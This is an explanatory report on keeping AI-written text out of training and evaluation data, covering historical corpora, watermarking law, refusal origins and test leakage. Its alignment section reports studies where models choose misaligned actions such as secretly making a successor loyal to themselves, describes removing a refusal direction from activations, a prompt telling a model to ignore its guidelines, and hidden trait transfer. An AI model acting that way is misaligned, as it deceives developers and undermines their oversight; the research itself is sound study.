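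Timestamps also need maintenance. Johnson explains that before Bitcoin or its cryptography becomes insecure, somebody has to timestamp the whole ledger in whatever replaces it, and later do the same for the replacement. If one ledger fails before the next is ready, the older timestamps lose their value.

### A corpus that stops in 1913

The main difficulty with a large corpus is keeping later text out of billions of words, rather than proving the age of one file. Luo and colleagues faced this problem when they built TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model meant to contain no information from after 1913. Its corpus holds about 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% comes from *Institutional Books*, Harvard's collection of scanned volumes. The rest includes books from the British Library, parliamentary debates, papers from the Royal Society and trial records from the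 Old Bailey, London's criminal court.

The team wrote rules to strip out later additions such as library stamps, catalogue numbers, notes about donors, web addresses and the names of modern editors. They also built a new tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) from the old text alone, because a ready-made one would have contained modern words.

Turning the base model into an assistant could also have let in modern text, because developers often use a current chatbot to write the example answers. Luo and colleagues instead took the answers from documents dated 1913 or earlier. A program rejected any answer containing a word or number missing from its source passage, except for a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". But Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people then checked these for modern knowledge. The team trained its own model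 on those examples to write questions for nearly 288,000 more.

To test the result, the researchers took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They first measured how much each description surprised the model:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the description) / length of the description in bytes

The base model's surprise averaged 1.24 for events up to the cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Llama 3.1, a modern model, showed no such rise around 1913. This is good evidence that the base model contains little information about later history, but a few leaked documents could go unnoticed in an average.

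The team therefore also asked the model to explain 1,744 of the events and give their dates. The best assistant version got 6.2% of the events before the cutoff fully right, and 0.1% of those after it, which is one event out of 1,168. But the model recalls little even of what it was supposed to learn. If it recalls only one in 16 of the events in its corpus, one correct answer about a later event suggests that the corpus mentions about 16 of them, or 1.4%. The same calculation gives 3% under a looser marking scheme that ignores the year. The real figure may be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an ordinary one and would be harder to recall.

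Luo and colleagues traced some of the leaks. The model's information that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 apparently came from *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a journal of the US House of Representatives that goes back to 1789. Harvard's catalogue can list later volumes of a series under the year of the first, so volumes published decades later passed the date filter. The researchers never found the source of the model's correct answer about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919. They also warn that their test can't detect subtler leaks, such as later social values. Other historical models have similar leaks, including one with a 1930 cutoff that could name the US president of 1936.

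A corpus with a 2021 cutoff could go wrong in the same way if everything in a journal or blog that began in 2015 were given that date. The event test would be less help here, because it could catch a post about the 2024 Olympics but not a recipe that a chatbot rewrote that year with no mention of recent events. Developers would have to rely on the date of each capture.

### Marking what AI writes

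Some governments and companies are trying the opposite approach of marking AI output, so that people can place more trust in anything unmarked. One method is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two equal groups at every step, and the model slightly favours one group. Readers don't notice, but software with the key can count the favoured tokens. A person would use about 100 of them in a 200-token passage, give or take seven, so a count of 140 is very unlikely to be chance. Rewriting or translating the passage weakens the pattern, and a short text has too few tokens for a reliable result.

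Another method is content credentials, a digitally signed record of how a file was made and edited. They work better for photographs than for prose, because copying a paragraph into a new document leaves the record behind. In 2020, when Adobe, the BBC and others were promoting an early version, Edwards pointed out that a forger can alter a file that has no credentials and then add them.

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty applied from 2 August 2026 to new systems and from 2 December to those already on the market. This timetable comes from an amending regulation published on 24 July, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises.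 Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

The law doesn't prescribe a method, but in June the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduced a voluntary code with practical guidance. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* reports that no single technique is effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems, so the code encourages companies to combine several. It suggests signed metadata and a watermark, and optionally a database of fingerprints or logged outputs, according to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Metadata and watermarks may both be unreliable for some content,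 such as text, and companies may need logs, according to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which describes a draft of the code.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic explained in August how it would mark Claude's text, and that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse. Companies that sign the code also agree to forbid users from deliberately removing metadata, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media. This ban is hard to enforce when someone retypes the text.

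### Why a missing mark doesn't mean a human author

Most existing AI text will never carry a mark. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that companies need not mark content that was in circulation before 2 August 2026, although the Commission recommends it where feasible. This exception covers nearly four years of output since ChatGPT's release. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the law exempts tools that assist with editing without substantially changing the user's text, and that the EU had not finished its common technical standards for marking when the duty took full effect. People can also run freely downloadable models on their own computers and switch the watermark off.

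The more AI text keeps a readable mark, the more strongly a missing mark suggests that a person wrote the text. Suppose AI wrote 35% of new pages, roughly the share that several of the studies of new pages found, and no human page carries a mark by mistake.

| AI pages with a readable mark | AI share of the unmarked pages |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 95% | 3% |

Marks would therefore have to survive on nearly all AI text before unmarked new pages were almost as free of it as an old snapshot. A developer could also use a detector, which makes mistakes too but may catch some AI pages that have lost their marks.

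The Internet Archive is recording some AI output directly. *Ask Me Twice (Memory in the age of ephemeral AI)* (Graham, 2026) presents a project, also called *Ask Me Twice*, in which staff question many chatbots on a regular schedule and save the answers in the Wayback Machine. Slashdot's *The Internet Archive Now Captures AI-Generated Content, Including Google's AI Overviews* quotes a CNN report that the team was writing hundreds of questions a day, based on the news. The collection will help historians and journalists see what chatbots told people at a given time, and it provides dated samples of AI prose. It can't show whether a chatbot wrote a particular article, because it contains only a tiny fraction of all answers. Only the AI companies could keep a log complete enough for that, and it would contain many private conversations.

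### Certifying new human writing

The simplest form of certification is a declaration by the writer. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025 that relies on one. A digital signature can prove who made the declaration and a timestamp can prove when, but neither can prove that it is true. Drafts and keystroke records are better evidence, although a chatbot can produce drafts and a person can retype its text with natural speed and pauses.

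Supervision is more convincing. Writers could work in a room without phones or internet access, as students do in an exam. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take 1,500 hours to write at 500 words an hour. If writers earn $20 an hour and one supervisor on the same pay watches ten of them, the text costs about $33,000 per million tokens, compared with about $100 for secondhand books by the earlier estimate.

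At that price, ten million tokens of supervised writing would cost $330,000, which a well-funded research group could afford. A corpus the size of DeepSeek's, at 33 trillion tokens, would cost more than a trillion dollars. Developers who want new human text in bulk will have to accept weaker evidence, such as a publisher's reputation, a contract that bans AI use, or spot checks on a sample of writers.

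## Does alignment research need text free of AI output?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Most of it doesn't depend on text free of AI output, and some researchers have made models behave better by adding AI-written text to pretraining. Clean text matters for the narrower question of whether a model would refuse requests, describe itself as a machine or scheme against its developers if it had never read another AI's words or accounts of how AI behaves. Researchers have more than enough old text to study this, but few large, modern models have been trained on it.

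### What a base model may have copied

To find out where an assistant's behaviour comes from, researchers often compare the assistant with its base model. If the base model already refuses to explain how to pick a lock, they may conclude that it learned to refuse from human writing. But if the corpus contains ChatGPT's refusals, the base model may be imitating an earlier assistant.

Text about AI is a separate concern, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A base model prompted to respond as an AI predicts what an AI would say, based on news reports, research papers and science fiction. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for cases where training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave worse.

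Post-training doesn't erase what a model learned earlier. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal patterns corresponding to character traits form very early in pretraining, and that researchers can still use these early patterns to change the finished assistant's behaviour.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct demonstration. The researchers wrote a constitution (a list of principles for an assistant) and had an AI model write short first-person comments on about 51 million pretraining documents, citing the constitution's numbered articles. They then removed every example that cited a particular article from the post-training data. The assistant still cited the missing articles about a fifth as often as it did after full post-training, while a model trained without the comments never cited those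 articles. The experiment shows that AI text in pretraining can resurface in an assistant, but it doesn't measure how often AI text from the web does, because the comments were much more uniform than that text and each one followed a special marker.

### Refusals before and after ChatGPT

The best-known early evidence comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*. They gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions, and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests.

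Two of the models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, came out after ChatGPT and may have learned from its refusals. The third, Meta's LLaMA 1, was trained on web pages collected before November 2022 and still refused about half of the harmful requests, so copying ChatGPT can't be the only reason base models refuse. One commenter's explanation is that human assistants also turn down improper requests. A model continuing a dialogue with a speaker labelled "Assistant" may predict that this one will too.

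The team found a clearer difference inside the models. As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared these for the two kinds of request:

refusal direction = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests

Adding this direction to a model's activations should make it refuse more often. To take it away, the researchers subtracted the part of the activations that lies along it. If a is a list of activations and r is the refusal direction scaled to a length of one, then:

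new activations = a − (a · r) × r

In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, removing the refusal direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals, and a direction calculated from the chat model also worked on the base model. Post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed. In the LLaMA 1 base model, adding the direction produced refusals, but removing it didn't stop them. The base model's refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations.

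The newer base models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT text, but Kissane and colleagues point to other possible explanations. LLaMA 1, the only one of the three models with a clean corpus, was also weaker and sometimes just repeated the instruction. A commenter added that Qwen's developers put synthetic data and worked examples of instructions into the pretraining data for their next model, Qwen2, and that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's corpus. Either practice could change how a model refuses, even without any ChatGPT text from the web.

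The discussion below the post also includes a test of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, the English collection from 2020. The 12-billion-parameter model refused 13% of harmful requests, but it refused all of them when the prompt began by introducing a helpful AI assistant, often with a reply that it couldn't do the task. Two sentences in a prompt can evidently change the refusal rate more than the age of the corpus does, so refusal rates are a poor measure of contamination. The internal differences are more informative, but the evidence for them comes from a single old model.

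### Where "As an AI language model" comes from

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) tests the copying theory by counting phrases in the training data. It compares Pythia with OLMo 2, a newer open model whose developers published its base version and each stage of post-training. Dolma, a corpus that includes some chatbot transcripts, represents OLMo 2's pretraining data. The table shows how often certain phrases occur per billion tokens. The instruction data are example conversations for post-training, and the preference data are pairs of better and worse answers.

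| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Instruction data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

Šekrst expected the OLMo 2 base model to have picked up the standard chatbot denial from the web, and Pythia not to have. She gave both models the unfinished sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have" and measured the relative probability of six possible next words, including "feelings" and "access". Contrary to her prediction, Pythia gave "feelings" a higher probability (0.5%) than OLMo 2 did (0.1%). Both gave more than 90% to "access", which people often write about not having.

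The probability of "feelings" rose to 25% after OLMo 2 was trained on the instruction data. The number of examples doesn't explain the jump. The instruction data contain the phrase "as an AI language model" about 1,700 times, and the four trillion tokens of pretraining data would contain it about 1,100 times if it were as common there as in Dolma. But the examples in the instruction data are concentrated in only 0.65 billion tokens, in conversations where the assistant is speaking. The few chatbot transcripts scattered through the pretraining data had little effect on the base model's default answers.

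However, they may have affected what it could say. Šekrst asked the models about their inner life in several ways and collected tens of thousands of continuations. Pythia described itself as an AI in 62 of 42,500 continuations, all of them accidental on inspection. The OLMo 2 base model did so in 765 of 40,000, or 1.9%, and about three-quarters of these came from prompts to continue a story about a chatbot. The newer base model could write lines for an AI character but seldom spoke as one without such a prompt.

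Model size may explain part of this difference, since the Pythia model had 410 million parameters and OLMo 2 had about a billion. Longer training is a less likely cause, because OLMo 2 already described itself as an AI after 147 billion tokens, about half of what Pythia was trained on in total.

The finished OLMo 2 assistant described itself as an AI in 34% of continuations with the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, and in 5% without them. When asked plainly whether it was conscious, it said no 23 times out of 25, but when told to ignore its guidelines, it said yes 19 times out of 25. Šekrst concludes that neither answer is evidence about what the model experiences.

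Training on text free of AI output wouldn't solve that problem, because people constantly describe their own feelings. Pythia, which was trained on almost no chatbot text, answered questions about consciousness in the voice of a human character, such as someone discussing meditation. A claim of consciousness from a model trained only on old text might just repeat what people say.

The study's largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters, and Dolma only approximates OLMo 2's real pretraining data. Dolma also predates much of the growth in AI text, so a corpus collected in 2026 could contain far more chatbot language. The result is good evidence that a trace of chatbot text isn't enough to make denial a small model's default, but it doesn't show what a large share of such text would do to a large model.

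### Stories about how AI behaves

Tice and colleagues trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying mainly the text about AI in the training data. One model's corpus was unfiltered. For another, the team removed documents that matched a list of terms covering general discussion of AI and hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The list flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data. Two further models were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

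Each test scenario cast the model as an AI and offered it two actions. In one scenario, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table gives the share of answers in which the model chose the misaligned action, meaning the one that went against its developers' intentions. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the second column but not the new ones in the third. The last two columns use the same scenarios as the second, and the final column adds an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

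| Pretraining text | Base model | Base model, new scenarios | After post-training | After post-training, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. After post-training, the benefit of removing that discussion shrank from 14 percentage points to between 4 and 10, depending on the instruction at the start of the prompt, while most of the benefit of the good examples remained.

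The third row is the most surprising, because the model that had read extra stories about badly behaved AI behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But when they added such stories only near the end of base training, the finished models chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time. A clean corpus is therefore not necessarily the safest starting point, and the effect of a text can depend on when the model reads it.

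The test has several weaknesses. Models only had to choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting over days with access to real software. The team trained each model only once, and each question in the main set had thousands of synthetic documents about similar situations. The good examples also helped in the new scenarios, which partly addresses that last concern. But ordinary fiction with kind AI characters worked much less well, so the improvement may depend on examples that closely resemble the test.

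### Filtering by date and filtering by subject

The filter behind the fall from 45% to 31% selected documents by subject, not date, so the result is not an argument for pre-2022 text. The main corpus, DCLM, comes from web pages that Common Crawl collected before 2023, and only about 4% of the tokens came from ClimbMix, a newer collection. The unfiltered model's 45% therefore came from training on text that was already mostly older than ChatGPT.

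People wrote about dangerous machines long before chatbots existed. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, artificial workers wipe out nearly all of humanity. The film *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968, and by 2022 the web held decades of film summaries, fan discussions and research on how an AI might deceive its makers. A vintage model whose training text ends in 1913 would avoid most of this material, but a 2021 cutoff would keep it.

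| Kind of text | Cutoff of 1 January 2022 | Filter for AI as a subject |
|---|---|---|
| Stories about hostile machines from before 2022 | Keeps it | Removes it |
| Chatbot transcripts that mention AI | Removes it | Removes it |
| A chatbot's recipe, posted without a label | Removes it | Keeps it |
| A human report on the 2024 Olympics | Removes it | Keeps it |

Researchers need to filter training text by subject to keep a model from reading about AI misbehaving, and by date to keep it from reading AI-written prose. Avoiding both kinds of text takes both filters, and filtering old text by subject is easier than filtering newer text because researchers don't also have to find unlabelled chatbot writing.

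Tice and colleagues also ran their test on some existing assistants, and the results don't suggest that an older corpus makes a model better behaved. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, Llama 2, whose pretraining text ends around September 2022, chose the misaligned action 44% of the time. OLMo 3, a much newer model of similar size, did so 15% of the time. The two models had very different post-training, so this doesn't show that newer text is safer, but any harm from the newer text was small enough for other differences to outweigh.

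### Human characters in base models

If assistants learn much of their character from human writing, AI text in the corpus may matter less. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for the assistant's character inside several models. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, recorded its activations, and subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour. The result is a direction, like the one for refusal, that measures how much the model is acting as its usual assistant.

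Lu and colleagues calculated this direction from two finished assistants, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and added it to the corresponding base models. They then had the base models complete sentences such as "My job is to". With the direction added, the models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often about religious purposes. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant inherits much of its character from helpful human roles and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training.

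This fits Šekrst's finding that OLMo 2's habit of speaking as an AI came mainly from the instruction data. But both base models in this test date from 2024, and their corpora could already include a lot of chatbot text. The models may have learned from it that a therapist and a consultant sound alike, or that helpful people are always friendly. To rule this out, researchers would have to repeat the test on a base model trained only on older text and on an assistant made from that model.

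### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Some research suggests that AI text can affect a model in ways that no reader would notice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes expressed a love of cats as well, an effect called subliminal learning.

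In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found the same effect in ordinary prose. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase texts without changing their meaning. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. They conclude that developers can't detect the transfer by inspecting a text's content.

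If this happened on the web, it would be one of the best arguments for filtering by date. A date filter would remove the text, but a subject filter would let it through because it reads like any other text.

The known cases differ greatly from web text, though. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect failed when the teacher and student came from different base models, and AI text on the web comes from many models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect in open models to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters and keeps the original ones fixed. Pretraining updates all of a model's parameters, so if this explanation is right, the effect may not occur there. OpenAI's models couldn't be examined in the same way because the company doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service. Subliminal learning is a good reason to keep clean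 text for comparison, but nobody has shown that it happens through ordinary web pages.

### Adding text instead of removing it

For a developer who only wants a better-behaved model, adding AI-written text worked best in the experiments. Minder and colleagues trained some models on web text with their AI-written comments, some on the same text without the comments, and some on text that skipped harmful documents. The models trained with the comments throughout pretraining followed the constitution best and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. The comments made up about half a percent of the corpus.

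Researchers disagree about whether a developer can wait and repair a finished base model. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples in the last 1% of base training. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model trained on such examples from the start. Minder and colleagues found that comments added late in training helped models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers, but didn't improve their choices in moral dilemmas. The results may differ because many of the good examples described situations close to the test questions, while the dilemmas were new. Late training may therefore be enough to teach specific answers but not broader values.

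If text seen early in training does shape a model's values in ways that are hard to change later, developers have more reason to care about what is in the corpus. That doesn't mean they should prefer old text, since the early training text that helped in this experiment was written by Qwen3.5, a 2026 model.

### The clean models that survive

Researchers can already download several models trained on text from before ChatGPT. Pythia is particularly useful because its developers published its training corpus, the Pile, as well as copies of the models saved at many points in training. Anyone can search the Pile for a phrase and see how the models' use of it changed during training.

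Models that only their owner can run are less likely to stay available. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, studied how post-training changes a model's writing style. They chose davinci-002, a replacement for OpenAI's original GPT-3 models, as their most important base model because newer ones might have trained on other models' output, and they compared it to steel from before the nuclear age. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 1 September 2021. But OpenAI's *Deprecations* page scheduled its shutdown for 28 September 2026, and by November OpenAI no longer listed it among upcoming shutdowns. Researchers who want to repeat the study probably can't run the model any more.

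Models are also getting harder to check. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) compared what developers disclosed about pretraining in successive releases. Disclosure fell in 11 of 24 comparisons and rose in six. Meta named the sources of LLaMA 1's text and gave the share from each, but its later reports contain no equivalent list. None of the 27 releases with downloadable models but limited access to the training materials came with enough information for outsiders to reproduce the corpus. Without the corpus, nobody outside the company can count chatbot phrases in it as Šekrst did.

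The surviving clean models are also small and weak by current standards, which limits what researchers can learn from them. When Minder and colleagues moved from a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens to a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion, the improvement on moral dilemmas over ordinary pretraining grew from about 2 percentage points to 18. An experiment at the smaller size alone would have found almost no improvement. Small scale could also explain why Šekrst's prediction failed, since both base models were even smaller. Researchers also can't determine whether a capable model would deceive its developers by testing one that often repeats the question.

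### What only dated text can test

Researchers who want to measure the effect of AI text need a corpus with none in it. They could train one model on 500 billion tokens of pre-2022 text, a second on the same text with chatbot transcripts mixed in, and a third with AI-written articles on ordinary subjects mixed in instead. Matching the estimated share of AI pages on the web would mean replacing 24% of the corpus, or about 120 billion tokens. The researchers would then give all three models the same post-training and compare their refusals and how they describe themselves. Because the models share the same old text, differences in news, slang and website design can't explain the results.

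The same design wouldn't work nearly as well with recent text. The detector in the earlier example left AI writing on 3.7% of the pages it passed, so a model meant to be free of AI text would still be trained on a good deal of it. Deleting every page with the words "as an AI language model" would miss refusals and opinions that chatbots phrased in other ways. New text written under supervision would contain no AI output, but at the earlier estimate of $33,000 per million tokens, 500 billion tokens would cost more than $16 billion.

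Training a modern design on pre-2022 text would also better test whether refusal mechanisms like those in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 can develop without chatbot examples. LLaMA 1 left this question open because it was both older and less capable than those models. A modern design would remove the difference in capability. If the new model's refusals worked as they do in Gemma 2, ChatGPT's influence would be an unlikely explanation for the mechanism.

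To study deception or resistance to shutdown, researchers would also have to filter out old text about AI. If a capable model trained without AI output or stories about AI still schemed, imitation of fictional machines would be a poor explanation. But the model could still be imitating the many scheming people in history and literature.

The cost of computing is a bigger obstacle than the supply of text. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or $40,000 at $2 an hour. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on all 13 trillion usable tokens in Common Crawl's old snapshots would have about ten times the parameters and 24 times the text, so it would need about 240 times as much computing and cost roughly $10 million. Training three such models to compare them properly would cost about $30 million, which a leading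 AI company could easily afford but few universities could.

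## Do valid evaluations need pre-2022 text?

Most evaluations of language models don't need pre-2022 text, and for some it is a poor choice. An evaluation can mislead if the model has already read the questions or answers in training, which is called test leakage, or if AI-written material passes as human. Using pre-2022 text protects well against disguised AI writing but not against leakage. It can make leakage worse, because public text from before 2022 is probably in every major model's training data.

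Whether AI-written text or prior training on the test material is the bigger problem depends on the test. A program can check the answers to a mathematics test, so it makes little difference whether a person or a chatbot wrote the problems, but a model trained on them has an unfair advantage. The results of a study comparing AI prose with human prose are worthless if chatbots wrote many of the "human" samples.

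### What leakage does to a score

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, mixed copies of a 5,000-problem mathematics test into the training data of small language models. Up to ten copies barely changed the models' scores, but at around 100 copies the scores rose sharply. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics. The largest model had only 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the reworded problems when trained without the test. A more capable model might learn something general from test solutions in its training data.

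A single copy was enough to affect a more sensitive measure, how well a model predicts the official solutions. One copy made up about 0.02% of the largest model's training text, yet almost all the models trained on one or more copies predicted the solutions better than the estimated limit for training on clean data with any amount of computing power. A test that scores a model by the probability it gives to the right answer is therefore easier to distort than one that requires it to write out a whole solution.

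Commercial models also show signs of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, used LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 programming problems from dated contests. Relative to newer models, GPT-4o's solve rate was nine percentage points higher on problems from the five months before its October 2023 training cutoff than on problems from the five months after. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similar drop at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant drop at any other date tested.

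### Human blog posts and their AI versions

*SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) tests whether AI writing has a recognisable structure as well as recognisable wording. This required human-written prose from a genre now full of AI text, so Madler collected 2,250 posts that the Wayback Machine had saved from the blogs of 268 companies between 2008 and 2022. A model turned each post into a brief, and five recent models each wrote a new post from it, producing 11,250 AI versions.

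Another model then answered 176 questions about the structure of every post, such as whether it ended by restating its main point. A classifier trained on the answers misjudged 29 of 1,740 posts from companies that were not in its training data. When the AI models reworded their own posts, the classifier mistook 18 of 1,450 for human writing, up from nine. The AI posts tended to announce their argument at the start, contrast a modern method with an outdated one and finish with a summary, while the human posts varied much more.

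By these counts, the classifier also labelled 20 of the 290 human posts (about 7%) as AI. It is better at describing AI writing in bulk than at judging a single page. Some of those labels could be right, since a third of the archived copies date from 2022, well after GPT-3's release.

Because the old posts were public, the five models may have been trained on them. Madler looked for any sequence of 13 words that appeared in both a human post and one of its AI versions. Only 0.19% of the pairs had one, and excluding those pairs made almost no difference. So the models rarely copied the posts, though they could have memorized a post's argument without repeating 13 words in a row. That would do little harm in this study, because memorization would make an AI version harder to tell from the original. But it would invalidate a test that asked a model to predict how a post continued.

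A bigger problem is that the human posts are from 2022 or earlier and the AI versions are from August 2026, so changes in blogging fashion could explain some of the differences. Madler found that structure was almost useless for predicting when a human post was written, but that check only compares old posts with one another, so it doesn't show how people write company blogs in 2026. Madler also has a commercial interest in the subject, as the owner of a company that sells help with appearing in AI search results.

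### Old text that nobody has scanned

Other tests need old text because no living person can reliably supply the right answers. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer like a writer from a particular setting between 1831 and 1930, such as a contributor to a theosophical magazine in 1903. Its 866 questions use answers taken from 187 texts of the period.

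They chose many of the texts at random from Harvard's *Institutional Books*, which any developer can download, and rejected well-known authors whom people often quote online. To check for leakage, they removed an unguessable name from each of 60 passages and asked four modern models to fill it in. The models got none right in 240 attempts. Evidently, a model may be unable to recite a book that was in its training corpus, or at least freely available for it.

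Underwood and colleagues still conclude that "it is now too late to create a genuinely sequestered test set", meaning one that no developer could have trained on. They published only a sample of the questions and suggest that developers of historical models leave the tested volumes out of training.

Their conclusion is right about books that libraries have already scanned, but much old writing exists only on paper. Family letters, diaries, minutes of local societies and handwritten exam scripts from before 2022 avoid both leakage and AI authorship, as long as a postmark or an archive's records confirm the date. A few hundred pages would be enough for a useful test. Printed books are becoming less safe to use because Anthropic and Amazon have had so many scanned.

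Such a test has to stay private, and it may not last long. If researchers send the questions to a model on a company's servers, the company receives a copy. The writers or their heirs may also object. A box of letters from one family is also a poor sample of how people write.

### Human baselines

A score of 65% on a test may be good or bad, depending on how hard the questions are. Researchers therefore often collect a human baseline, the score that people get on the same questions. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, in 2020. Mechanical Turk workers without specialist training scored 34.5% on it, and they could not have used ChatGPT, which was released in 2022. Their score is still reliable, but a new model's score may not be, because the questions have been online since 2020 and could be in its training data.

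Collecting a new baseline online is risky because some participants will use a chatbot. Suppose people score 60% unaided, a chatbot scores 90%, and 30% of the participants secretly copy its answers:

measured baseline = 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 90% = 69%

A new model that scores 65% would then look worse than people, although it is better than they are without help.

Human baselines for writing are at risk in the same way. Researchers need stories written by people to test whether readers prefer a model's. Old stories are reliably human-written, but they may be in the model's training data, and readers may recognise them or notice that they are dated.

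### Why wordfreq stopped

Word-frequency databases are another kind of human baseline. One of the best known, wordfreq, by the computational linguist Robyn Speer, is no longer updated, and its data run to about 2021. It records how often people use each word in more than 40 languages, based on sources such as Wikipedia, film subtitles, news, books, web pages, Twitter and Reddit.

In September 2024 Speer announced that there would be no more updates, and wrote, "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans." The web had always contained spam, but Speer considered it manageable and often easy to recognise. Text from language models looks like real language, and it distorts the counts for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve".

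Words that AI favours can become much more common even if people wrote most of the text. If AI wrote 24% of the text in a sample and used a word 20 times as often as people do, the word would appear 5.6 times as often in the sample as in human writing.

Speer had other reasons for ending wordfreq besides AI text. Twitter and Reddit, which had supplied informal language, had closed off their data or begun charging for it, and Speer no longer wanted to work in a field dominated by generative AI. The end of wordfreq is therefore evidence that one experienced specialist no longer trusted the available text, but it doesn't prove that nobody can measure current usage. Linguists can still record conversations or collect writing from people they know, though this costs far more than downloading web pages.

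### Annotators and survey respondents who use AI

Paid annotators label data, rate answers and write short texts for researchers. Rickard warned in 2023 that Mechanical Turk workers were using language models, drawing on an experiment by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West. The researchers asked 44 workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated from the wording and keystroke records that 33% to 46% had used a model. The sample was small, and chatbots are especially good at summarising.

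In a larger follow-up, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated the share at about 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to use one, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. The summaries written with AI were good but resembled one another, which is a particular problem for researchers studying how people differ.

Surveys have the same problem. Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that about a third of participants recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, admitted using a language model to answer open-ended survey questions, and others may have done so without admitting it. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI program that filled in whole surveys in the character of an invented person. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated answers. This shows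 that the usual checks would miss a good program, but not how many real respondents are programs.

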